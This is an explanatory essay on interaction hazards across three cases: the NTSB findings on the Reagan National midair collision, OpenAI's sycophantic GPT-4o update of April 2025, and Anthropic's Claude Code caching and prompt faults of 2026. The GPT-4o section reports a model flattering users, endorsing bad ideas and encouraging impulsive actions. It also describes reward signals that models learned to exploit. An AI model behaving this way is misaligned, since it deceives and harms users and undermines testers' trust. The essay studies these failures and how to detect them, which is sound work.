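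*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, which Homendy presented to Congress, gives the board's full analysis of what followed. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to runway 33, but radio interference blocked the word "circling". Five airplanes were approaching from the south, and from the helicopter they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. He had probably picked out the wrong airplane.

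Twenty seconds before the collision, with an alarm sounding in the tower, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone on board pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he could see the traffic. The jet's pilots noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert, giving either crew the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn or climb, could have prevented the collision.

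### Who managed what

| Element | Who managed it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter Route 4 | The tower's manager proposed changes; a regional FAA director approved them and had to review the chart every year | It ran beneath the approach to runway 33 and had no side boundaries |
| Approach to runway 33 | Tower controllers offered it; airline crews could refuse | Only about 4 per cent of arrivals used it, so helicopter pilots rarely expected it |
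| Altimeter tolerances | The Army maintained the helicopters and wrote their manuals | Permitted errors could add up to more than 100 feet |
| Visual separation | Controllers approved it; helicopter crews carried it out | It had no minimum distance |
| Combined controller positions | The tower's operations supervisor | One controller handled up to 12 aircraft |
| Arrival rate and spacing | The FAA set the rate; its Potomac approach facility spaced the arrivals; airlines chose their schedules | Departures did not fit between landings |
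| Cockpit collision alerts | The FAA, using technical standards from the industry body RTCA | No commands to climb or descend below 900 feet on the way down |

Without visual separation, controllers had to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Doing that all day would have meant repeatedly holding helicopters or telling airliners to abandon their landings. A former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots to separate themselves "99% of the time". An Army instructor admitted reporting traffic in sight before he had seen it, because otherwise he might have to wait. In November 2024, FAA compliance checkers heard controllers tell airline crews that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had said so. The NTSB described this drift as the normalization of deviance, Vaughan's phrase from the Challenger case.

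The tower had a separate position for a helicopter controller, but supervisors could combine it with the position that handled airplanes. On the day of the accident, they kept the two separate for only about 80 minutes, although they had enough staff to do so all evening. Some controllers preferred the combined position because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague and could build a fuller picture of the traffic. Combining the positions removed an interface, but it left one controller with more than he could easily follow. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. The radio frequencies also remained separate, so each crew could hear the controller but not the other crew, and the helicopter crew did not hear the jet's pilots accept runway 33.

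The jet carried a collision-avoidance system that announces nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, commands the pilots to climb or descend. Its designers disabled the commands near the ground to limit false alarms. About 20 seconds before the collision, the pilots heard "Traffic, traffic", but they were trained not to manoeuvre on that alert alone. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, a newer system that could issue commands down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. False alarms were also a problem in the tower, where the conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident.

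### The vertical margin

The maximum altitude on this part of Route 4 was 200 feet above sea level. The NTSB's urgent March 2025 report, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic*, calculated that an airplane on the normal three-degree descent to runway 33 would pass about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at that altitude over the east bank of the river. The gap would be smaller closer to the runway, where the airplane would be lower, and the chart did not specify how far from the bank a helicopter could fly.

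The Black Hawk's mechanical altimeter measured air pressure. Its permitted instrument errors and the disturbance from the rotor's airflow could add up to more than 100 feet. If it read 100 feet too low, a pilot who saw exactly 200 feet on the dial would really be at

200 + 100 = 300 feet,

which is 25 feet above the airliner's path at the bank. An airworthy instrument could use up the whole margin with the pilot flying precisely as the chart required. Army and FAA standards also allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude.

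The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, about 2,500 feet from the runway threshold. If the instructor's altimeter read 100 feet low, it would have shown about 178 feet, which was below the ceiling. Investigators could not measure the error of the wrecked altimeter, but the flight recorder showed a discrepancy of about 100 feet. They found the same discrepancy on three other helicopters from the battalion. Preflight checks could not reveal it because crews made them with the rotor stopped. The manufacturer's flight tests had shown that external fuel tanks increased the error, but the Army's manual had no correction for them.

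Of 523 helicopter flights on that section of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 went above the ceiling at some point. Altimeter error probably explains some of these, though gusts and inattention could explain others. Even with perfect altimeters, the route would have left far less than the usual 500 feet between helicopters and airplanes. FAA charting staff testified that nobody had designed the routes to separate the two. Army pilots generally believed that the ceiling kept them separated. "That's why the routes are published," one told investigators. Of four PSA pilots interviewed, only one knew the routes and their altitudes.

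### From crowded arrivals to runway 33

The controller offered runway 33 because airliners were arriving too close together on runway 1. Potomac, a regional control facility, guides arrivals until they are about five nautical miles from the airport, then hands them to the tower. The tower wanted four miles between landings so that departures could fit in the gaps. A previously scheduled FAA study, begun the day after the accident, found that 90 per cent of arrivals were four miles apart at the handover, but only 60 per cent still were at the runway. Potomac would have had to hand them over five miles apart to leave four miles at the runway. A reviewer who checked only the handover would have found a minor problem and missed that 40 per cent of landings left the tower less space than it needed.

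Potomac's controllers had little room to hold aircraft, and the facility before them sometimes sent aircraft too close together. The airport accepted up to 36 arrivals an hour in good weather, compared with 24 to 28 at three airports with similar runways. Airlines had switched to larger aircraft that often needed runway 1, and they bunched their flights around the turn of the hour. In May 2023 Potomac asked to reduce the rate to 32. The tower's operations manager said that district managers called the request "too political" and told staff to drop it. For at least ten years, Potomac had also had a system that could schedule arrivals more evenly, but had never turned it on.

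If the tower slowed an airplane down, the queue behind it grew, and Potomac had to manage it again. Controllers preferred to send one of every few arrivals to runway 33, which opened a gap on runway 1 without delaying anyone. On the night of the accident, nine of the 16 arrivals after 8:15 p.m. had less than four miles of spacing, including flight 5342. The controller had first asked the crew ahead of flight 5342 to take runway 33, but they declined. Every airplane he moved to runway 33 crossed Route 4 at low altitude, so making room between airliners created conflicts with helicopters.

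Controllers usually dealt with that conflict by telling helicopters to wait. One Army pilot who had flown Route 4 about 200 times had met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. Controllers had held him back whenever he was nearing its path. But no written procedure required this, and the controller did not do it on 29 January.

### Warnings and close encounters

The FAA published the helicopter chart in 1986 as a safety measure. The NTSB had recommended it after a Boeing 727 and a helicopter were cleared to take off from the airport on conflicting paths at about the same time.

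In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the later accident. Tower controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. Former members recalled no formal reply, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for "continuity of government operations or security". They raised the idea again in later years. The NTSB could not obtain any documents recording these exchanges, so this account relies on memory.

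The group later proposed a smaller change, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the chart, including the place where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. In 2023 the charting office accepted the group's other proposals, which adjusted helicopter zones to reduce noise, but refused the hotspots because its specifications reserved that term for movements on the ground. The office was responsible for deciding which symbols belonged on the chart, but nobody took up the controllers' concern about collisions. The FAA also had no record of the yearly chart reviews that its rules required.

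Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings. Airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, and within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times. These counts don't directly measure danger, because a helicopter pilot who watches an airliner pass half a mile away may be keeping visual separation, as the rules allow. Encounters also clustered under the approaches to runways 1 and 19, so the data did not single out the place where the collision happened, but they did show that controllers were routinely relying on pilots' eyesight.

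The FAA had the widest access to these records. Its software produced 874 reports of risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but its reviewers did not classify any of them as a near mid-air collision. They looked mainly for broken rules, and visual separation has no required minimum distance. PSA studied its own pilots' reports but had no access to the radar-based data. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme, ask the FAA for data or monitor its helicopters' flight data. Its brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions until shortly before the accident, and its pilots had submitted no hazard reports in the previous year. When a helicopter set off a collision alert in an airliner, the helicopter's pilot might never find out. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had set off such alerts.

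### An unexamined interaction and a known hazard

Nobody seems to have compared the altimeter's tolerances with the gap above Route 4. The NTSB concluded that both the FAA and the Army had missed the incompatibility. Simple addition would have revealed it, but the FAA set the route's ceiling and the Army managed the instruments. This part of the case fits the idea of an interaction hazard well, because the altimeter met its specification and no pilot could see the error.

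The conflict between the route and the runway was different, because controllers had identified it and proposed remedies. The proposals reached the tower's manager and, in the case of the hotspots, the charting office, but there is no evidence that they reached the regional director who could approve a new route. If the explanation about security was accurate, someone may have weighed the risk and accepted it; otherwise, the proposal was lost.

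The route's position, a known hazard, mattered more than the altimeter error. Moving the route would have made that error harmless at this crossing, whereas accurate altimeters would still have left only 75 feet of vertical separation. Police, the Coast Guard and government continuity flights had good reason to want a direct route, but the FAA could have kept it open except when aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15 (the same strip in the other direction). The NTSB recommended this in March 2025 and expected closures to be infrequent, since runway 33 handled about 4 per cent of arrivals and runway 15 about 5 per cent of departures.

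Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) described the causes as many smaller issues, "each perhaps benign on their own". That is true of the altimeter error but understates the rest. A 75-foot gap was inadequate by itself, and anyone seriously reviewing the chart each year should have questioned it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, followed by the agency's failure to review the routes and act on recommendations. It also lists overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the tower team's performance, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter error.

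### The FAA, the Army and later changes

At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that the agency had missed signs of the risk, including its dependence on visual separation. An Army instructor testified that pilots could reasonably expect an error of 50 or 70 feet not to be catastrophic. The Army's safety director conceded that its safety officers were overstretched and said the Army was changing how it allocated staff. In August 2025 the Army told pilots of Black Hawks fitted for external tanks to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude, which would cover only half the discrepancy investigators had found.

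The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the accident and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. It also cut the arrival rate on runway 1 to 30 an hour in good weather, below the 32 that Potomac had requested in 2023. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, with a new office to bring its parts together.

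The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA. They include designing helicopter routes with vertical separation from approach paths, publishing a database of close encounters, and promptly notifying everyone involved in one. The board also wants aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In the board's simulations, it would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. In November 2024, the FAA had declined to add to its ADS-B requirements, although one of its senior officials supported an ADS-B In requirement at the hearing. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB*, a September article for the aviation news site AVweb, that the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The FAA had still not said whether it would require ADS-B In, but it was reviewing helicopter routes in six cities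 and had finished reviews in four others.

In August 2026 the FAA began investigating why an airplane had taken off from Reagan National as the president's helicopter approached, according to WTOP News' *Investigators look at why a plane was allowed to take off* (2026). Three months later the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, warned of continuing risks at the airport. Ryan (2026) reported in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* that the Academies called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of the airport's capacity.

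## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of an honest or useful answer. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

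Unlike the FAA and the Army at Reagan National, OpenAI did test its changes in combination beforehand, but its tests still missed the problem.

### How OpenAI built the update

Much of the public evidence about the update comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review published a week after the release. To build a model like GPT-4o, engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text. They train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models, and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The signals have different weights, which affect the overall score when an answer does well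 on one signal and badly on another.

For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to this process separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates it for release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that engineers made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. The winner was known internally as HH.

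The update changed how ChatGPT handled user feedback and memory (its use of what it has stored about a user) and added fresher training data, among other things. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an "early assessment" and gave no results for versions trained without one of the changes, which would have tested it directly.

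### A worked example

An invented example shows how two harmless changes could do this. Suppose training uses one main reward signal, and two teams each propose adding a new one, with the weights always summing to 1. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on each new signal. A flattering answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.9 on each new one.

Each team tests its own signal at a weight of 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the main signal:

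honest: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88

flattering: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82

The honest answer wins in both tests, so both teams report, correctly, that their signal does not make the model flatter people. The company then adds both signals at 0.2, and the weight of the main signal falls to 0.6:

honest: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76

flattering: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.84

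With the main signal alone, honesty leads flattery by 0.20. Each new signal reduces that lead by 0.14, whether or not the other is present. Honesty still leads by 0.06 with one new signal, but trails by 0.08 with both, so training now favours flattery. If the teams had reported the size of the lead instead of only the winner, anyone could have seen that adding both signals would erase it. But they could have reported it only if they were measuring flattery.

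The real update was messier, because OpenAI identified only one new reward signal, and memory works differently, by changing the information the model has about the user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that such features are very hard to test, because testers would have to invent users who together cover the whole range of normal use.

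### A bad combination or one bad ingredient

Another, simpler explanation is that the thumbs-up signal was a mistake by itself. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH afterwards found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Lambert thinks the new signal was probably too easy for the model to exploit. He quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, as happens when a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

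If the signal alone was enough to cause the sycophancy, the episode was closer to a component failure than to an interaction hazard. OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial doesn't rule this out, because even a sycophantic change would pass a test that cannot detect sycophancy.

ChatGPT was also sycophantic before these changes were combined. After users complained about the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which included the version from late March. Models from other developers behave in similar ways. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 versions of openly available models from five families at successive stages of training. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer because the user objected, but every model that had gone through the later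 stages of training did. Even the base models, however, deferred to claims in the prompt. Ordinary training can therefore produce some sycophancy without an unlucky combination of changes. The April changes probably strengthened an existing tendency, but the public evidence does not show how much of the increase came from the thumbs-up signal alone.

### What the release checks could detect

The offline tests ran the finished model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but the tests could detect only faults that someone had thought to write questions for, and none tracked sycophancy.

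Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly dealt with harm done by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They could miss a user whom ChatGPT encourages to quit a job on impulse, because that person is not malicious and may never mention a crisis. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

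OpenAI reserved two checks for special cases. Frontier-risk tests measure whether a very capable model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so they would not have detected flattery. In red teaming, testers inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour, and they might have noticed the flattery. But OpenAI used red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it may not have red-teamed it.

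In the user trials, a small number of people used the new model while OpenAI recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Flattery would have counted as success on these measures. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The trials were also not independent of the training. The new reward signal came from the same kind of ratings, so whatever the model had learned from it was likely to do well in the trials.

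The expert testers found a problem. They are experienced designers who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and they were the only reviewers looking for problems that nobody had defined in advance.

### The testers' doubts

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers described the problem. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off, and too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

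OpenAI considered holding back the update over testers' subjective doubts, despite its good scores, but decided to launch it. Lambert has some sympathy for the decision. He writes that models that feel odd are common, and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to weigh against the testers' impression, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure.

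Like Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers had a concern that they could not quantify, but OpenAI could have measured it fairly easily. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on such tests. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the update was urgent, so a short delay to test for sycophancy would have done little harm.

Nobody had measured how the combined changes affected sycophancy, and a better test would have helped. OpenAI already knew of the general risk. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood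 them as nobody ever had. The release tests therefore did not reflect everything OpenAI knew. The people in charge did hear the testers' doubts, but released the update anyway. That decision was the most important failure, because a pause would have given OpenAI a chance to discover what the tests had missed.

Requiring integration review would not have been enough here, because OpenAI had already evaluated the combined model and tried it on real users. Testing an assembled system catches a harm only if a test measures it, or if someone notices it and can delay the release.

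### The rollback and the new rules

Users noticed the flattery almost immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the version from late March, which took about a day. That version was sycophantic too, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain harm that continued through the spring and summer.

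OpenAI promised that problems with personality, deception, hallucination or reliability could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

### Whether the changes worked

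By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy and training against it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores from a fixed set of test conversations, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its successor, the main version of GPT-5, scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

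But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal, so the model may have learned partly to score well with the grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that making such blatant flattery subtler was an improvement, but warns that in the long run this kind of training could teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, found a smaller improvement. In ChatGPT's chat window, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. When the auditors tested GPT-5 through the developer interface in October 2025, its behaviour was the reverse of what a test in August had found, so results from release day may not describe the model people are using two months later.

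*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and finds no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. All of the models offered users more supporting than opposing considerations. However, even chatbots deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices, which is some reason for caution about claims of harm.

OpenAI widened its tests in October 2025, when its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, one of the subjects the release process had not covered in April. But the commercial pressure remained. That same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

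Reward signals also continued to have effects that nobody had predicted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several models began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had trained them to adopt a "Nerdy" personality if the user chose it, and the reward signal for that personality happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, perhaps partly because engineers reused the model's own answers as training examples. Users and employees noticed the habit without any failing test to alert them, and GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause. The habit was mostly harmless, but a more dangerous one could have spread in the same way.

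OpenAI has since begun looking for problems it has not named in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company replays past conversations, using a candidate model to generate new responses. OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations, tracking 20 kinds of bad behaviour and searching for new ones. The method would probably have produced numbers to support the testers' doubts about HH, although a replay cannot show how a real person would have reacted to the new answers. OpenAI also uses AI models to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to judge whether ChatGPT was responsible. That search could easily miss sycophancy, because flattery often improves people's mood.

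## The faults in Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, complained for weeks that it had become forgetful, repetitive and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three separate changes. These changes altered the software around the model, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o update altered the model itself. One of them contained a fault that human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed.

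The harm was poor product quality, not physical danger. Customers got worse code and reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Some cancelled their subscriptions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. Dave Kennedy, who runs a cybersecurity company, warned that novice programmers might miss the flaws and put serious defects into working software. That would be a worse harm, but Nolan reports no case of it.

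### The product, the interface and the stored reasoning

Claude Code is a program that runs in a programmer's terminal, where it reads files and writes and executes code. It manages the session, keeps a record of it, and sends requests to Anthropic's models through the company's application programming interface (API), which outside software also uses. The model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code must send the session history with each one.

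That history includes the model's own reasoning. Claude works through a problem in writing before it answers, and Anthropic's guide *Thinking* tells developers to send this reasoning back with later requests so that Claude can continue where it left off. A separate setting controls whether the user sees the reasoning, so a program can hide it from the screen and still return it to the model in full.

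Processing a long history from scratch is slow and expensive, so Anthropic stores recently processed text in a cache and reuses it when the next request begins the same way. It deletes the stored text after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. A user who returned after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) could use up a significant part of their usage limit on the next message.

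### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten waits so long that the program seemed frozen | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make old sessions quicker and cheaper to resume | A fault removed reasoning on every later turn |
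| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Make a wordy new model, Opus 4.7, briefer | Coding quality fell |

The first change, to medium effort, was a misjudged trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change in a message inside the program and made the setting easier to find when users complained, but most users stayed on medium. Reviewers had measured the loss in capability but underestimated how much customers would mind it, so the fault did not come from an interaction they had missed.

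Only the first two changes were in effect at the same time, from 26 March to 7 April. The third began six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. Together, the three changes still looked like one broad and inconsistent decline, because each affected different users on different dates. The first would not have affected a programmer who had manually set the effort to high, and the second would not have affected one who never left a session idle. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

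The effort setting also gave the company an early explanation for users' complaints. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Cherny pointed to the setting. It was a real cause and could plausibly explain almost any report of careless work, including those caused by the caching fault.

Outsiders also had trouble interpreting the evidence. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading many files before an edit to editing sooner. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning but had not reduced it. According to Nolan, she dated the shift to late February and early March, so it seems to have begun before the first of the three changes. Anthropic's three causes may therefore not explain everything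 users noticed. Another possible contributor is a February feature that let Opus 4.6 adjust how much it reasoned.

### How the caching fault worked

When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the cache no longer held its text, so Anthropic would have to process the whole history again. The engineers decided to shorten that one request by leaving out old reasoning. They used an existing API instruction that removes all but the most recent blocks of reasoning, and set it to keep one. Claude Code was supposed to go back to sending the full reasoning after that request.

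Because of the fault, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code kept sending the instruction with every request until the user restarted it. On each of those turns, the model received only its most recent block of reasoning.

Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks Claude for another repair. Claude decides not to edit a shared settings file, because a second program depends on it, and starts the repair elsewhere. Two turns later, Claude can still see which files it edited but has lost its reasoning for avoiding the settings file, so it may well edit that file next. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the message counted as a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind the step it was carrying out.

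The fault also made old sessions more expensive to continue, although the optimisation was meant to make them cheaper to resume. Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for the instruction, explains that removing reasoning makes the cache useless from the point of removal onwards. Claude Code removed more reasoning on each turn, so its requests kept missing the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits early.

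### How it passed the checks

Anthropic located the fault in the interaction between Claude Code's management of the session history, the API, and the model's reasoning. Each request from Claude Code was acceptable in isolation, the API carried out a valid instruction, and the model worked with whatever reasoning it received. A reviewer could see the error only by following the instruction from one request to the next and knowing what it did to the stored reasoning. Inspecting the history on the user's computer would have helped little, because the API removes reasoning on Anthropic's servers and leaves the program's own copy complete.

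The designers wanted Claude Code to send the instruction once, but it sent it repeatedly. One component had failed to do its job, so this was still not a pure interaction hazard. A test that let a session go idle and then inspected the second request could have found the error without involving the model. The interaction explains why the mistake was hard to recognise, and why it damaged Claude's memory and also affected users' usage limits.

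The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests of small pieces of code, end-to-end tests of the whole program, automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. If most of these checks used fresh sessions, having many of them gave little extra protection. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison doubts that idle sessions are unusual. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), he wrote that he had 11 of them open and probably spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is a heavy user and may not be typical, but many people leave their work for an hour.

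### Interactions that hid the fault

Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce. One was on how messages were queued on Anthropic's servers and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore did not see the problem even when they tested the version customers had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

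Claude became forgetful because the program kept sending an instruction that removed reasoning the model needed. If Anthropic had switched off the two experiments, its engineers could have found the fault sooner, but Claude would have been just as forgetful in the affected sessions, because the experiments did not cause the problem. The display change even protected users wherever it suppressed the fault. At Three Mile Island, a long-standing leak from the relief valve similarly helped hide that the valve had stuck open, because the leak had already made the drain-pipe readings unreliable.

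Engineers can look for harmful interactions before release by asking what each part needs from the others. Interactions that hide a fault matter most once something has gone wrong, and engineers can get around them by recreating the affected user's conditions as exactly as possible. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. That would take them out of some internal experiments, but it would not have been enough here, because the display change masked the fault in public versions too. The company also promised to release some changes gradually, which should help more because engineers can compare users who have a change with users who don't have it yet.

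### The back-test of automated review

Anthropic's automated reviewer, Code Review, uses a team of AI agents to examine each pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs it on nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of its findings as incorrect. These figures suggest that the tool finds many faults and raises few false alarms, but they do not show how many faults it misses. Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that the agents are specialized, each looking for a different class of problem, and that a later step checks their findings.

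During the investigation, Anthropic ran Code Review again on the pull requests that had caused the problems. When given the additional repositories (separately stored collections of code) needed for complete context, Opus 4.7 found the caching fault, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The extra code probably mattered, because a reviewer who sees only one side of an interface may be unable to recognise a fault that depends on the other side. The failure of Opus 4.6 suggests that access to the code was not enough and that the reviewer also had to be able to connect what it read. But Anthropic did not report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the fault without the additional repositories, so the comparison between the two reviewers does not show how much the extra code helped. Anthropic still responded by building support for more repositories into the tool.

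The back-test examined only one fault, after the event, so it cannot show whether AI reviewers would remove the limit on integration work in general. A model can give different answers to the same question, and Anthropic did not say how many times it ran the test. The engineers also knew which pull requests were to blame and which repositories were relevant, whereas before the release someone would have had to choose the repositories without knowing what the fault was. A better test would mix many past faults with harmless changes, without telling the reviewer which were which, and count both misses and false alarms.

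### The prompt change

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline.

While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation), using a broader set of tests. One test showed that a line was linked to a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it. The drop could be partly chance, since running more tests gives more chances for a stray bad result, but its appearance in both models makes that less likely. The engineers had written the line with Opus 4.7 in mind, but it had also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

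Anthropic wrote that the line hurt quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. The figure it published cannot establish this. If Q is the test score, removing the line from the new prompt measures:

Q(other changes + length limits) − Q(other changes) = −3%

To show that the combination was at fault, the engineers would also have to add the line to the old prompt and measure:

Q(old prompt + length limits) − Q(old prompt)

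If this second difference were also −3 per cent, the length limits would be harmful by themselves. If it were close to zero, the harm would come from the combination. Anthropic did not publish the second figure, so readers cannot tell whether the harm came from an interaction or from a bad instruction that the first set of tests was too narrow to detect.

### The infrastructure faults of 2025

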